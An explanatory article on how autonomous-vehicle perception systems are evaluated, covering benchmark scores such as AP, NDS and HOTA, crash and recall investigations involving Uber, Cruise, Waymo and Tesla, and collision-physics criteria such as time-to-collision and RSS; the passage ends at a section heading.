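# Evaluating the perception systems of autonomous vehicles beyond accuracy: safety, explanation and human criteria

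## How perception systems are scored and what the scores leave out

An automated vehicle's perception system uses data from cameras and other sensors to detect, classify and track nearby objects. The software that steers and brakes the vehicle works from the resulting list of objects. Researchers compare perception systems mostly on public benchmarks, which are collections of recorded drives where human annotators have drawn a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. A system ranks higher the more closely its list matches the annotators' boxes.

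The usual scores measure how well a perception system's output agrees with labels, which doesn't show whether an error would have endangered anyone, whether the system's explanations of its detections are true, or whether it detects children as reliably as adults. Engineers, psychologists, auditors and lawyers have studied these questions with their own methods, from crash investigation to laboratory experiments. Readers need to know how the usual scores are calculated to see what this work adds.

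### From the sensors to the planner

Most automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras record colour and edges, which help distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, but they are poor at judging distance. Lidar uses laser pulses to locate objects precisely, but its returns are sparse and its maximum range is typically 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser and its positions less precise. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the most widely used driving datasets, describes these trade-offs.

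A detector, typically a trained neural network, converts sensor data into boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" and a confidence between 0 and 1; many detectors also estimate speed. A tracker then links the boxes over time, so that a van detected now and again half a second later counts as one van with one history. The resulting list goes to the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the possible faults in this list by what is uncertain: an object's state (the speed of a real car is too low), its existence (the car is absent from the list) or its class (a pedestrian appears as a cyclist). A false negative is a real object that the system missed, and a false positive is a reported object that does not exist.

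*Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, a challenge page from the robotaxi company Waymo, contrasts this modular design with systems that learn to map raw sensor data straight to driving actions. Such a system need not produce an object list, and without one the scores below cannot be calculated.

Nearly all of these scores come from open-loop testing, in which the perception system processes recorded data and cannot affect the drive. Human experts drove the nuScenes cars, so if a detector misses a pedestrian, the driver still brakes. In closed-loop testing, the system's outputs help control the vehicle, usually in simulation, and the same error can cause a collision. Open-loop testing is far easier to organise because any number of algorithms can run on the same recordings.

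### Deciding what counts as found

Scoring begins by pairing the boxes a system reports with labelled boxes, which serve as ground truth. One common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total space they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The rules in Waymo's *3D Detection* require an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

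The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Suppose a detector places a box 30 cm too far forward. If the object is a car 4.5 m long, the IoU is still 0.88 and the car counts as detected. If it is a pedestrian whose box measures 60 cm in that direction, the IoU drops to 0.33, which counts as one false negative and one false positive, although the detector did detect the person.

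For this reason Caesar and colleagues matched by centre distance, counting a box if its centre lies within a set distance of the labelled centre on the ground plane. The matching rule affects how methods rank. With IoU matching, small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles scored zero, so the camera-based methods could not be ranked. With a 2 m centre distance, the camera-based detector MonoDIS overtook both lidar-based methods on bicycles. Waymo also relaxed its rule for cameras, using a separate measure for its *3D camera only detection* leaderboard because cameras estimate depth with limited accuracy. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that under a similar depth-tolerant measure, camera-based detectors can even outperform lidar-based ones.

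### Precision, recall and the composite scores

With the pairs settled, TP is the number of true positives, FP of false positives and FN of false negatives. Two ratios follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system reported. Both depend on how confident a box must be before it enters the list. A lower threshold finds more objects and lets in more phantoms. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole range of thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write it as a sum over successive thresholds n:

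AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at threshold n. Take five labelled cyclists and a detector whose boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, right. Each correct box adds 0.2 to recall, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8, so AP is 0.71. Had the wrong box been the least confident, AP would be 0.80. AP thus depends partly on how well a detector sorts its own guesses. A vehicle on the road runs at whatever threshold its engineers set, and AP does not reveal how good the system is at that particular setting.

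Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision (AP) over the object classes. nuScenes also averages over matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and excludes the parts of the precision-recall curve where recall or precision is under 10%, because they are noisy.

The ranking score in nuScenes, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), adds a judgement on how accurate the matched boxes are:

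NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP))) / 10

The sum covers five average errors (mTP) for the matched boxes: position in metres; size, as 1 minus the IoU of the aligned boxes; heading in radians; velocity in metres per second; and attributes such as sitting or standing, as 1 minus the share classified correctly. These errors therefore determine half the score, and how well the system finds objects determines the other half.

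In the original paper, PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images, had almost the same mAP (30.5% and 30.4%) but very different NDS (45.3% and 38.4%). The NDS gap came mainly from MonoDIS's larger errors in position (0.74 m against 0.52 m) and velocity (1.55 m/s against 0.32 m/s). The formula caps every error at 1, so MonoDIS received no credit for velocity and would have scored the same with an error of 15 m/s. PointPillars was better on cars and pedestrians, but despite its higher NDS it hardly detected bicycles, with an AP of 1.1% against 24.5% for MonoDIS. Both detectors are now obsolete, but *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still applies the formula unchanged.

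### Scores for tracking

Trackers can go wrong in a further way, by confusing one object with another. The oldest of the common scores, Multi-Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA), adds up all the errors and divides by the number of labelled boxes (GT):

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

IDSW is the number of identity switches, the moments at which a tracked object receives a new identity. IDF1 pairs whole trajectories instead of single boxes. Each real trajectory gets at most one predicted partner, and only boxes that fit this pairing count as correct (IDTP). Everything else is an identity false negative (IDFN) or an identity false positive (IDFP):

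IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + 0.5 × IDFN + 0.5 × IDFP)

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argued that MOTA overweights detection and IDF1 overweights identity. Their own score, Higher Order Tracking Accuracy, is the geometric mean of one part for each:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

AssA measures how far real and predicted trajectories coincide. For each correctly matched box, it divides the number of boxes the two trajectories share by the number that belong to either, then averages the results over all such boxes. The final HOTA score is an average over 19 matching thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95, so precise boxes also raise it.

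The differences between the three are easiest to see with a single car that is in view for 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames a second. In this example, two trackers place their boxes perfectly whenever they detect the car. One detects it in every frame but gives it a new identity halfway through, while the other keeps the same identity but detects the car in only 50 frames.

| | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
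|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen throughout, new identity after 50 frames | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Car seen in 50 of 100 frames, identity kept | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The tracker that missed the car half the time scores higher on IDF1. That ranking may be right for analysing a football match, but for driver assistance, Luiten and colleagues consider detecting every pedestrian crucial and think that linking the detections over time may matter less.

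None of the three reflects how a tracker's misses are spread over time. The second row of the table stays the same whether the tracker misses every other frame or loses the car for five seconds, although a planner could compensate for the brief misses far more easily. The nuScenes team therefore added the longest gap duration, the longest time for which a tracker loses an object, and the track initialisation duration, the time it takes to start tracking the object. MonoDIS had the shortest gaps of the three trackers they compared, although its main tracking score was 4.5%, compared with 17.9% for the leader. However, nuScenes treats these durations as secondary and ranks trackers by AMOTA, a variant of MOTA averaged over many recall levels. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge that no metric explicitly covers a tracker's maximum recall, which matters where very few misses are tolerable.

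### Two detectors with the same score

Averages over objects have a more basic limit. A hypothetical recorded moment contains ten labelled objects, five cars and five pedestrians. Two of the cars are parked 60 m away, another is directly ahead in the lane, and one pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. Detector A misses the two parked cars, while detector B misses the car ahead and the pedestrian at the kerb. Each detector finds the other eight objects and reports none that aren't there.

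Both detectors have a recall of 8/10, or 0.8, and a precision of 1. Detector A has an AP of 0.6 on cars and 1.0 on pedestrians, and Detector B has 0.8 on each, so both have an mAP of 0.8. (The nuScenes trimming of the precision-recall curve lowers both mAPs to 0.78.) If the boxes they report are equally accurate, they also have the same NDS.

One might object that mAP would usually differ between two such detectors, and it would. But look at what drives the difference when only the mix of objects changes:

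| Labelled objects | mAP, detector A (misses two parked cars) | mAP, detector B (misses car ahead and pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cars, 5 pedestrians | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 cars, 2 pedestrians | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 3 cars, 7 pedestrians | 0.67 | 0.76 |

A missed object lowers the score more when its class has few members. In the scene with seven pedestrians, the detector that would hit the car in front therefore scores higher. Such chance effects average out over thousands of scenes, but the calculation still gives no extra weight to the objects that matter. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same criticism, noting that established measures treat a car on a collision course as no more relevant than one driving away at higher speed. They propose weighting each object by its criticality, a graded measure of the danger it creates for the driving task.

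nuScenes already uses a blunter remedy. It scores no detection beyond a fixed range, 30 to 50 m depending on the class, so the parked cars at 60 m would not count. Detector A would then have a perfect mAP of 1.0, and detector B would fall to 0.73. But the two would tie again if the parked cars were 40 m away in a side street. A fixed range can also hide errors that matter, since a vehicle at 100 km/h covers 50 m in 1.8 seconds.

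### The choices behind a simple count

The range limit is one of many decisions that testers make before they can count correct, false and missed detections. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists more of these decisions than most published results would lead readers to expect.

The omissions begin with the labels used for scoring. Under the nuScenes instructions, annotators draw a box when they are "reasonably sure" of an object, and Hoss found no official statistics on how accurate the boxes are. The dataset also leaves out objects with no lidar or radar points, and Waymo's evaluation ignores boxes without lidar points. If the reference sensors miss a person, that person is absent from the ground truth, so a detector incurs no penalty for missing them too. Conversely, Fong and colleagues point out that a camera-only system can be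 penalized for missing an object that lidar or radar registered but no camera could see.

According to Hoss, whether an undetected, occluded object counts as a miss depends on what the tester expects of the system. Suppose a cyclist behind a truck is hidden from the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose perception is under test) but visible to the drone that supplies the reference data. A good tracker could retain the cyclist's track from a moment earlier, and some radar beams pass underneath trucks, so the tester might expect the system to detect the cyclist. But if the planner already accounts for the possibility that somebody is hidden there, the tester may reasonably leave the cyclist out of the evaluation.

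The matching rule can reject a detection that was good enough to drive on. Hoss gives the example of a system that detects only the rear of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the reported box covers the last 5 m, their centres are 3.5 m apart and the IoU is 0.42, so the box fails the 2 m centre-distance threshold and both of Waymo's IoU thresholds. The truck is counted as missed and the box as a false positive, even though the box gives a vehicle following behind the one fact it needs, the position of the truck's rear end. The rule can also accept a bad detection, because a box in the right place counts as a true positive even if its velocity is badly wrong.

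Testers commonly date a system's output to the moment when the sensors recorded the raw data, so a system that needs half a second to compute scores as well as an equally accurate one that needs a twentieth of a second. The nuScenes tracking evaluation works this way, although entrants can choose to report their computing speed. Testers must also decide whether one missed frame in the middle of a track is an error, and whether a pedestrian reported as a cyclist counts as a correct detection with the wrong label or as both a miss and a false detection.

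Hoss applied the checklist to one of his own earlier experiments and had to mark several items "not published", including the treatment of occluded objects and the confidence threshold. Such gaps are tolerable in early research, but they become serious when a manufacturer offers error counts as evidence that a vehicle is fit for public roads, because two honest testers could get different counts from the same recordings.

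### How the main benchmarks score entries today

The three leading public benchmarks have made these choices differently.

| | nuScenes | Waymo Open | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score for detection | NDS | mAPH, level 2 | Composite Detection Score |
| Matching rule | Centre distance, 0.5 to 4 m | IoU, 0.7 or 0.5 | Distance thresholds in metres |
| Classes in the ranking | 10 | 3 | 26 |
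| Range | 30 to 50 m, by class | No upper limit; separate results beyond 50 m | 150 m |
| Velocity error in the ranking score | Yes | No | No |

The "H" in Waymo's score stands for heading, so a true positive counts for more when its predicted heading is more accurate. Level 2 includes the difficult objects, such as those with five or fewer lidar points. Waymo's *3D Tracking* leaderboard still ranks by MOTA. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* page describes by far the most detailed set of classes, including wheelchairs, strollers and dogs. It also describes a Composite Detection Score, which combines AP with errors in position, shape and orientation.

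The organisers have shifted their attention somewhat away from detection. The 2025 challenges covered end-to-end driving, scenario generation and the behaviour of other road users, but not detection (Waymo, 2025). Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal round for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Entries to Waymo's *Real-time 3D Detection* leaderboard once had to run within 70 milliseconds per frame to compete for an award, but Waymo no longer measures latency and compares entries only on accuracy.

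Despite these gaps, the benchmarks are useful. A research group can test a new detector on them in an afternoon, without a vehicle or a test driver, and anyone with the same code and data can check the result. Their designers have also closed some loopholes. Waymo allows three submissions to the test set every 30 days, which limits tuning to the hidden labels. nuScenes has a single main ranking because researchers who used KITTI, the pioneering dataset of 2012, mostly reported results only for cars at "moderate" difficulty. The top entry for that category in KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* now scores 98.06%, which leaves little room to tell good detectors apart. By 2025, more than 4,000 papers had cited or used the Waymo dataset, and no other form of perception test allows comparison on a similar scale. There is also experimental evidence that NDS predicts how well a planner will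 drive better than mAP does.

### Questions that remain, and who asks them

An engineer deciding whether to release a new software version for road use needs to know which errors would change what the vehicle does. The two detectors above show why recall is not enough to identify these errors. The engineer also needs to know whether detections arrive in time and persist from one moment to the next. So does a remote operator, who helps a stuck vehicle from a control room and may have only the vehicle's camera images and object list to work from.

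Passengers rarely care about bounding boxes, but they may want to know why the car has just braked. They need an explanation that they can understand and use. A pleasing explanation can still misrepresent what the detector relied on. No leaderboard described here tests whether explanations are understandable and useful to passengers, or whether they are faithful to the detector.

Regulators have to ask which people a detector misses more often. Waymo's ranking puts all pedestrians in one class, and the Argoverse taxonomy separates only people in wheelchairs or on wheeled devices, so a detector could do worse on children or dark-skinned people without this being visible in its score. Regulators must also establish whether a manufacturer has met its legal duties, but the benchmarks set no pass mark. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the safety standards and found that they, too, leave the concrete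 design of perception tests largely open.

A crash investigator needs to know what the object list contained in the seconds before one particular impact, and what the planner did with it. The nuScenes validation score is an average over 6,019 labelled moments, so an investigator cannot use it to work out how the system performed at any one of them.

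## What crash and recall investigations show about perception failures

Benchmark recordings mostly show uneventful drives, whereas investigators begin with a crash or a dangerous incident and work back to what the software had detected and what it did next. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, names a probable cause and issues recommendations, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects across whole fleets. Manufacturers that recall vehicles or software file a report with NHTSA. These reports can be as short as four pages and contain only the manufacturer's account, so they deserve less trust than an NTSB report that draws on the vehicle's logs.

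### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a test operator behind the wheel, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, on a road lit by street lights. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) includes a log of how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

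| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
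| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after almost every change the software treated her as a stationary object. When a class lasted long enough to build up a new history of positions, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

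These errors used up the time in which the SUV could have stopped. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from the SUV's speed of 72 km/h takes about 42 m. The SUV was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact and, going by the logged speeds, still nearly 50 m away at 2.6 seconds. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 20 m remained.

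Even then the SUV did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the software would check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. This precaution against the perception system's false positives also delayed braking by a second when the detection was real. After the delay, the software began only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had reserved maximum braking for collisions that the SUV could still avoid entirely. The SUV hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

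The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not perception, as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that the company had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three.

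AP would have captured part of this failure. If the ground truth is a pedestrian label, each wrongly classified frame counts as a missed pedestrian, and each report of a vehicle or bicycle also counts as a false positive for that class. But AP would have counted her the same as any other missed pedestrian. The nuScenes range limit of 50 m or less would also have excluded nearly all of the switching between "vehicle" and "other" from the score.

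The NTSB found that the system kept tracking the woman until the crash. The software lost her history when her class changed, but this happened in path prediction, a stage after tracking. If her track kept the same identity number through those changes, a tracking score that ignored class would have shown no fault. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

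### San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian lost after the impact

The perception system of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, worked well until the car hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver had struck her first and thrown her into the car's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent found the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle.

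Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent identified three errors the software made after the collision. It failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car drove about 6 m at 12 km/h with the woman underneath, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). She survived with injuries.

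The car would have scored highly on AP and the tracking metrics up to the impact, but these metrics would probably have missed the errors that followed. Sensors on a car's roof and sides have a poor view of a person beneath it, and both nuScenes and Waymo exclude objects without sensor points from scoring. The woman would probably have disappeared from the ground truth at about the same time as she disappeared from the car's object list. No detection benchmark includes the point of contact in a collision, and benchmarks supply the recording vehicle's position, so errors in estimating it don't arise.

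The evidence is weaker here than for Tempe. Cruise hired the reviewers, Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), an analysis by a Carnegie Mellon researcher, relies on their work. It describes a 109-page legal report, much of it about who knew what and who told whom, and a redacted 86-page technical report. Outsiders cannot retrace the log as they can with Uber's. But the findings reflect badly on Cruise, which paid for them, so the reviewers are less likely to have invented or exaggerated the errors.

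### Phoenix, 2024: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
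- The perception system had assigned the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole stood in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define the damage score. It probably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car doesn't have to swerve for a plastic bag. If so, the perception system had detected the pole but rated it as nearly harmless. Waymo updated both the software and the maps in all 672 affected vehicles, so it is unclear from the filing how much of the problem each update solved.

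AP would not have captured the error, because none of the three leading benchmarks includes a utility pole class in its ranking. Adding one would not have helped much, since AP would have counted a correctly placed box as a success regardless of its damage score. The case is also relevant to the proposal to weight objects by criticality when scoring a detector, because Waymo's software seems to have used a similar weighting while driving, and the wrong weight contributed to a collision with an object the car had apparently detected.

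Other Waymo recalls involve hazards that are hard to represent as bounding boxes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes collisions with chains and gates. A 2026 NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These descriptions don't establish how much perception was to blame. But for an earlier recall over closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA listed a planned update that would detect when the vehicle is in such a zone, which suggests that detection was at least part of the problem.

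### Tesla: failing to notice that the cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. Just Auto reports that Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

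The agency has since counted nine crashes that may be related and is examining six more. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and is a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The latest public step by the agency appears to be its letter of 2 July 2026 asking Tesla for more data, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of the case closing.

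NHTSA describes two failures. In several crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", as quoted by Just Auto. The software meant to detect poor visibility also failed, or warned the driver too late. In the crashes under review, it gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to the March filing quoted in Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*. NHTSA (2026) is focusing its investigation on the second failure and will assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert drivers in time for them to respond.

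A missed car ahead is an ordinary false negative, and both AP and the tracking scores would reflect it if the test recordings included such glare or fog. Weather tests are therefore important. It can also be right to penalise a camera-only detector for missing an object that no camera could see, because the object is still on the road.

The missing alert would not affect either score. An empty road and a blinded camera can both produce an empty object list, and a planner or driver can't tell from the list alone which one produced it. A system that reports that it cannot see gets no higher AP for doing so.

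### School buses: a dispute over where the fault lies

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this behaviour to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly determine that a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on. By this account, the cars responded correctly to the bus at first, and the fault was in prediction and planning. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered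 3,067 vehicles, in December.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the fix, is harder to explain in this way. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these facts as preliminary, names no cause and doesn't cover what the assistant could see on the screen. The question suggests that the software had not determined whether the signals were active.

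On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The agency is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* in Claims Journal (2026). Neither NHTSA nor NTSB has yet determined whether perception, planning or remote assistance was at fault in those later incidents.

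The bus would count as detected in every frame under AP, and the tracking scores would be just as good. None of the ranking scores measures whether a bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out.

### The perception properties at stake

The table lists the perception properties central to these cases. The last row is provisional because the cause of the later school bus incidents has not yet been determined.

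| Property | Case | Does AP register a failure? | Does a tracking score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the right class over time | Uber | Yes, as an ordinary miss | Only if it separates classes |
| Keeping an object's history when its class changes | Uber | No | Only if its identity changes too |
| Locating a person who is touching or under the car | Cruise | Probably not, for lack of a label | Probably not |
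| Judging which part of the car made contact | Cruise | No | No |
| Knowing the car's own position | Cruise | No | No |
| Judging how harmful it would be to hit an object | Waymo, pole | No | No |
| Detecting vehicles in glare, fog or dust | Tesla | If the recordings include them | If the recordings include them |
| Noticing that the sensors cannot see well | Tesla | No | No |
| Reading an object's signals, such as flashing lights | Waymo, school buses | No | No |

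Some engineers would assign a few of these tasks to other parts of the vehicle, such as localisation or path prediction, but that division can leave gaps in testing. If one team tests the object list and another tests the planner with a perfect list, neither will find out what happens when an object changes class five times in three seconds.

### From single cases to general claims

A single good case report can prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe log shows step by step how the system treated a pedestrian it had detected as a series of new objects, which no average over thousands of scenes could have revealed. Cases also expose missing requirements, which can often be taken almost word for word from the remedy, such as keeping an object's history when its class changes or staying stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out. Engineers can turn these requirements into tests for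 other vehicles, including ones that have never crashed.

Crash and recall investigations cannot show how often perception software fails. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but calculating the software's failure rate would require knowing how many people had crossed in front of the cars away from a crosswalk. It would also require knowing how many times the software had misjudged those people without harm, and investigators rarely hear about such errors.

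Most of the incidents counted in NHTSA's school bus query came after Waymo's software fix, but that alone doesn't show that the fix made no difference. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and NHTSA opened its query 51 weeks after that. If the agency had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 40 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the number per week would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. School holidays and changes in fleet size would also affect the comparison. The real total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even a single incident after the fix is reason to ask whether the remedy was complete.

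Crash and recall cases also cannot establish which company's perception is better. FSD has a human driver who may or may not prevent a crash, while Waymo's cars drive without one, and the companies have different reporting duties. They also learn about failures differently. Waymo owns all its affected vehicles and found the first known school bus incident through its own monitoring, whereas NHTSA has raised the concern that crashes like those in the FSD investigation may be under-reported. A company that monitors its fleet closely can therefore have more documented failures than a rival whose perception is worse.

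## Deriving which objects must be seen from the physics of collision

Engineers can calculate in advance which objects are safety-relevant, meaning that the ego vehicle must perceive them to avoid a possible collision. The calculation uses positions, speeds and the limits of braking and steering, and does not require running a detector. If its assumptions hold, a detector can miss everything else without endangering anyone.

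### Stopping distance and time-to-collision

The simplest criterion is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop. With speed v, reaction time ρ and braking b, it is

d = vρ + v² / (2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the ego vehicle needs about 24 m to stop. But a circle of that radius doesn't reflect how other road users are moving. It includes a car 20 m behind that is driving away, and leaves out an oncoming car 60 m ahead that would hit the ego vehicle in two seconds if both kept going at 15 m/s.

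Time-to-collision (TTC) takes this motion into account by dividing the gap R by the closing speed Δv:

TTC = R / Δv

A short TTC usually signals danger, but some dangerous situations have a long TTC or none at all. If the ego vehicle follows 5 m behind another car at the same speed, TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the ego vehicle would probably hit the car in front if that car braked hard. A cyclist about to pass half a metre in front of the bumper has no TTC, because the formula predicts no collision. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, adds that TTC often covers only dangers in the driving direction, mostly ahead.

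The threshold is also largely a matter of choice. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, found values from 1.5 to 4 seconds in the literature. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, an object would become relevant at a distance of between 22.5 and 60 m, depending on the threshold chosen.

It is hard to measure how much TTC overlooks. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examined vehicles in nuScenes that detectors had missed and that, by the paper's calculation, required braking at more than 3 m/s². In 32% of these cases TTC was above 4 seconds, so even the widest threshold would have excluded them. Some were probably right to exclude, because the calculation also gave high braking values for many vehicles far off to the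 side.

### The safe distances of RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for planners that expresses the legal duty of care mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can rule out every crash, since a car hemmed in by traffic cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it, so they aim for a car that never causes a crash.

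For a car following another, RSS requires enough distance to stop even if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b, its minimum guaranteed braking rate, while the car ahead brakes at its maximum rate, B.

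Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards a stationary car, so w is zero and the last term disappears. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 7 m/s², the distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 18.3, or about 26 m. Only the braking varies in the next table.

| Braking the ego vehicle can count on | RSS distance to the stationary car |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (emergency stop, wet road) | 26 m |
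| 5 m/s² | 33 m |
| 3.5 m/s² (firm braking) | 44 m |
| 2 m/s² (roughly what packed snow allows) | 72 m |

A stationary car 40 m ahead is irrelevant in the first two rows and relevant in the other two. Whether a detector may miss it therefore depends on the brakes and the road surface, which no test of the detector measures. Raising the reaction time to 1.5 seconds, with braking back at 7 m/s², similarly extends the distance to 48 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left such values to be settled with regulators.

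RSS also accounts for the car that TTC ignored. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s too and can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is about 15 m, so a car 5 m ahead is relevant. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also covers oncoming cars, which share responsibility for avoiding the collision. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) turns these rules for planners into a requirement for perception by treating an object as safety-critical when it is closer than its RSS distance.

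### Worst cases derived from traffic law

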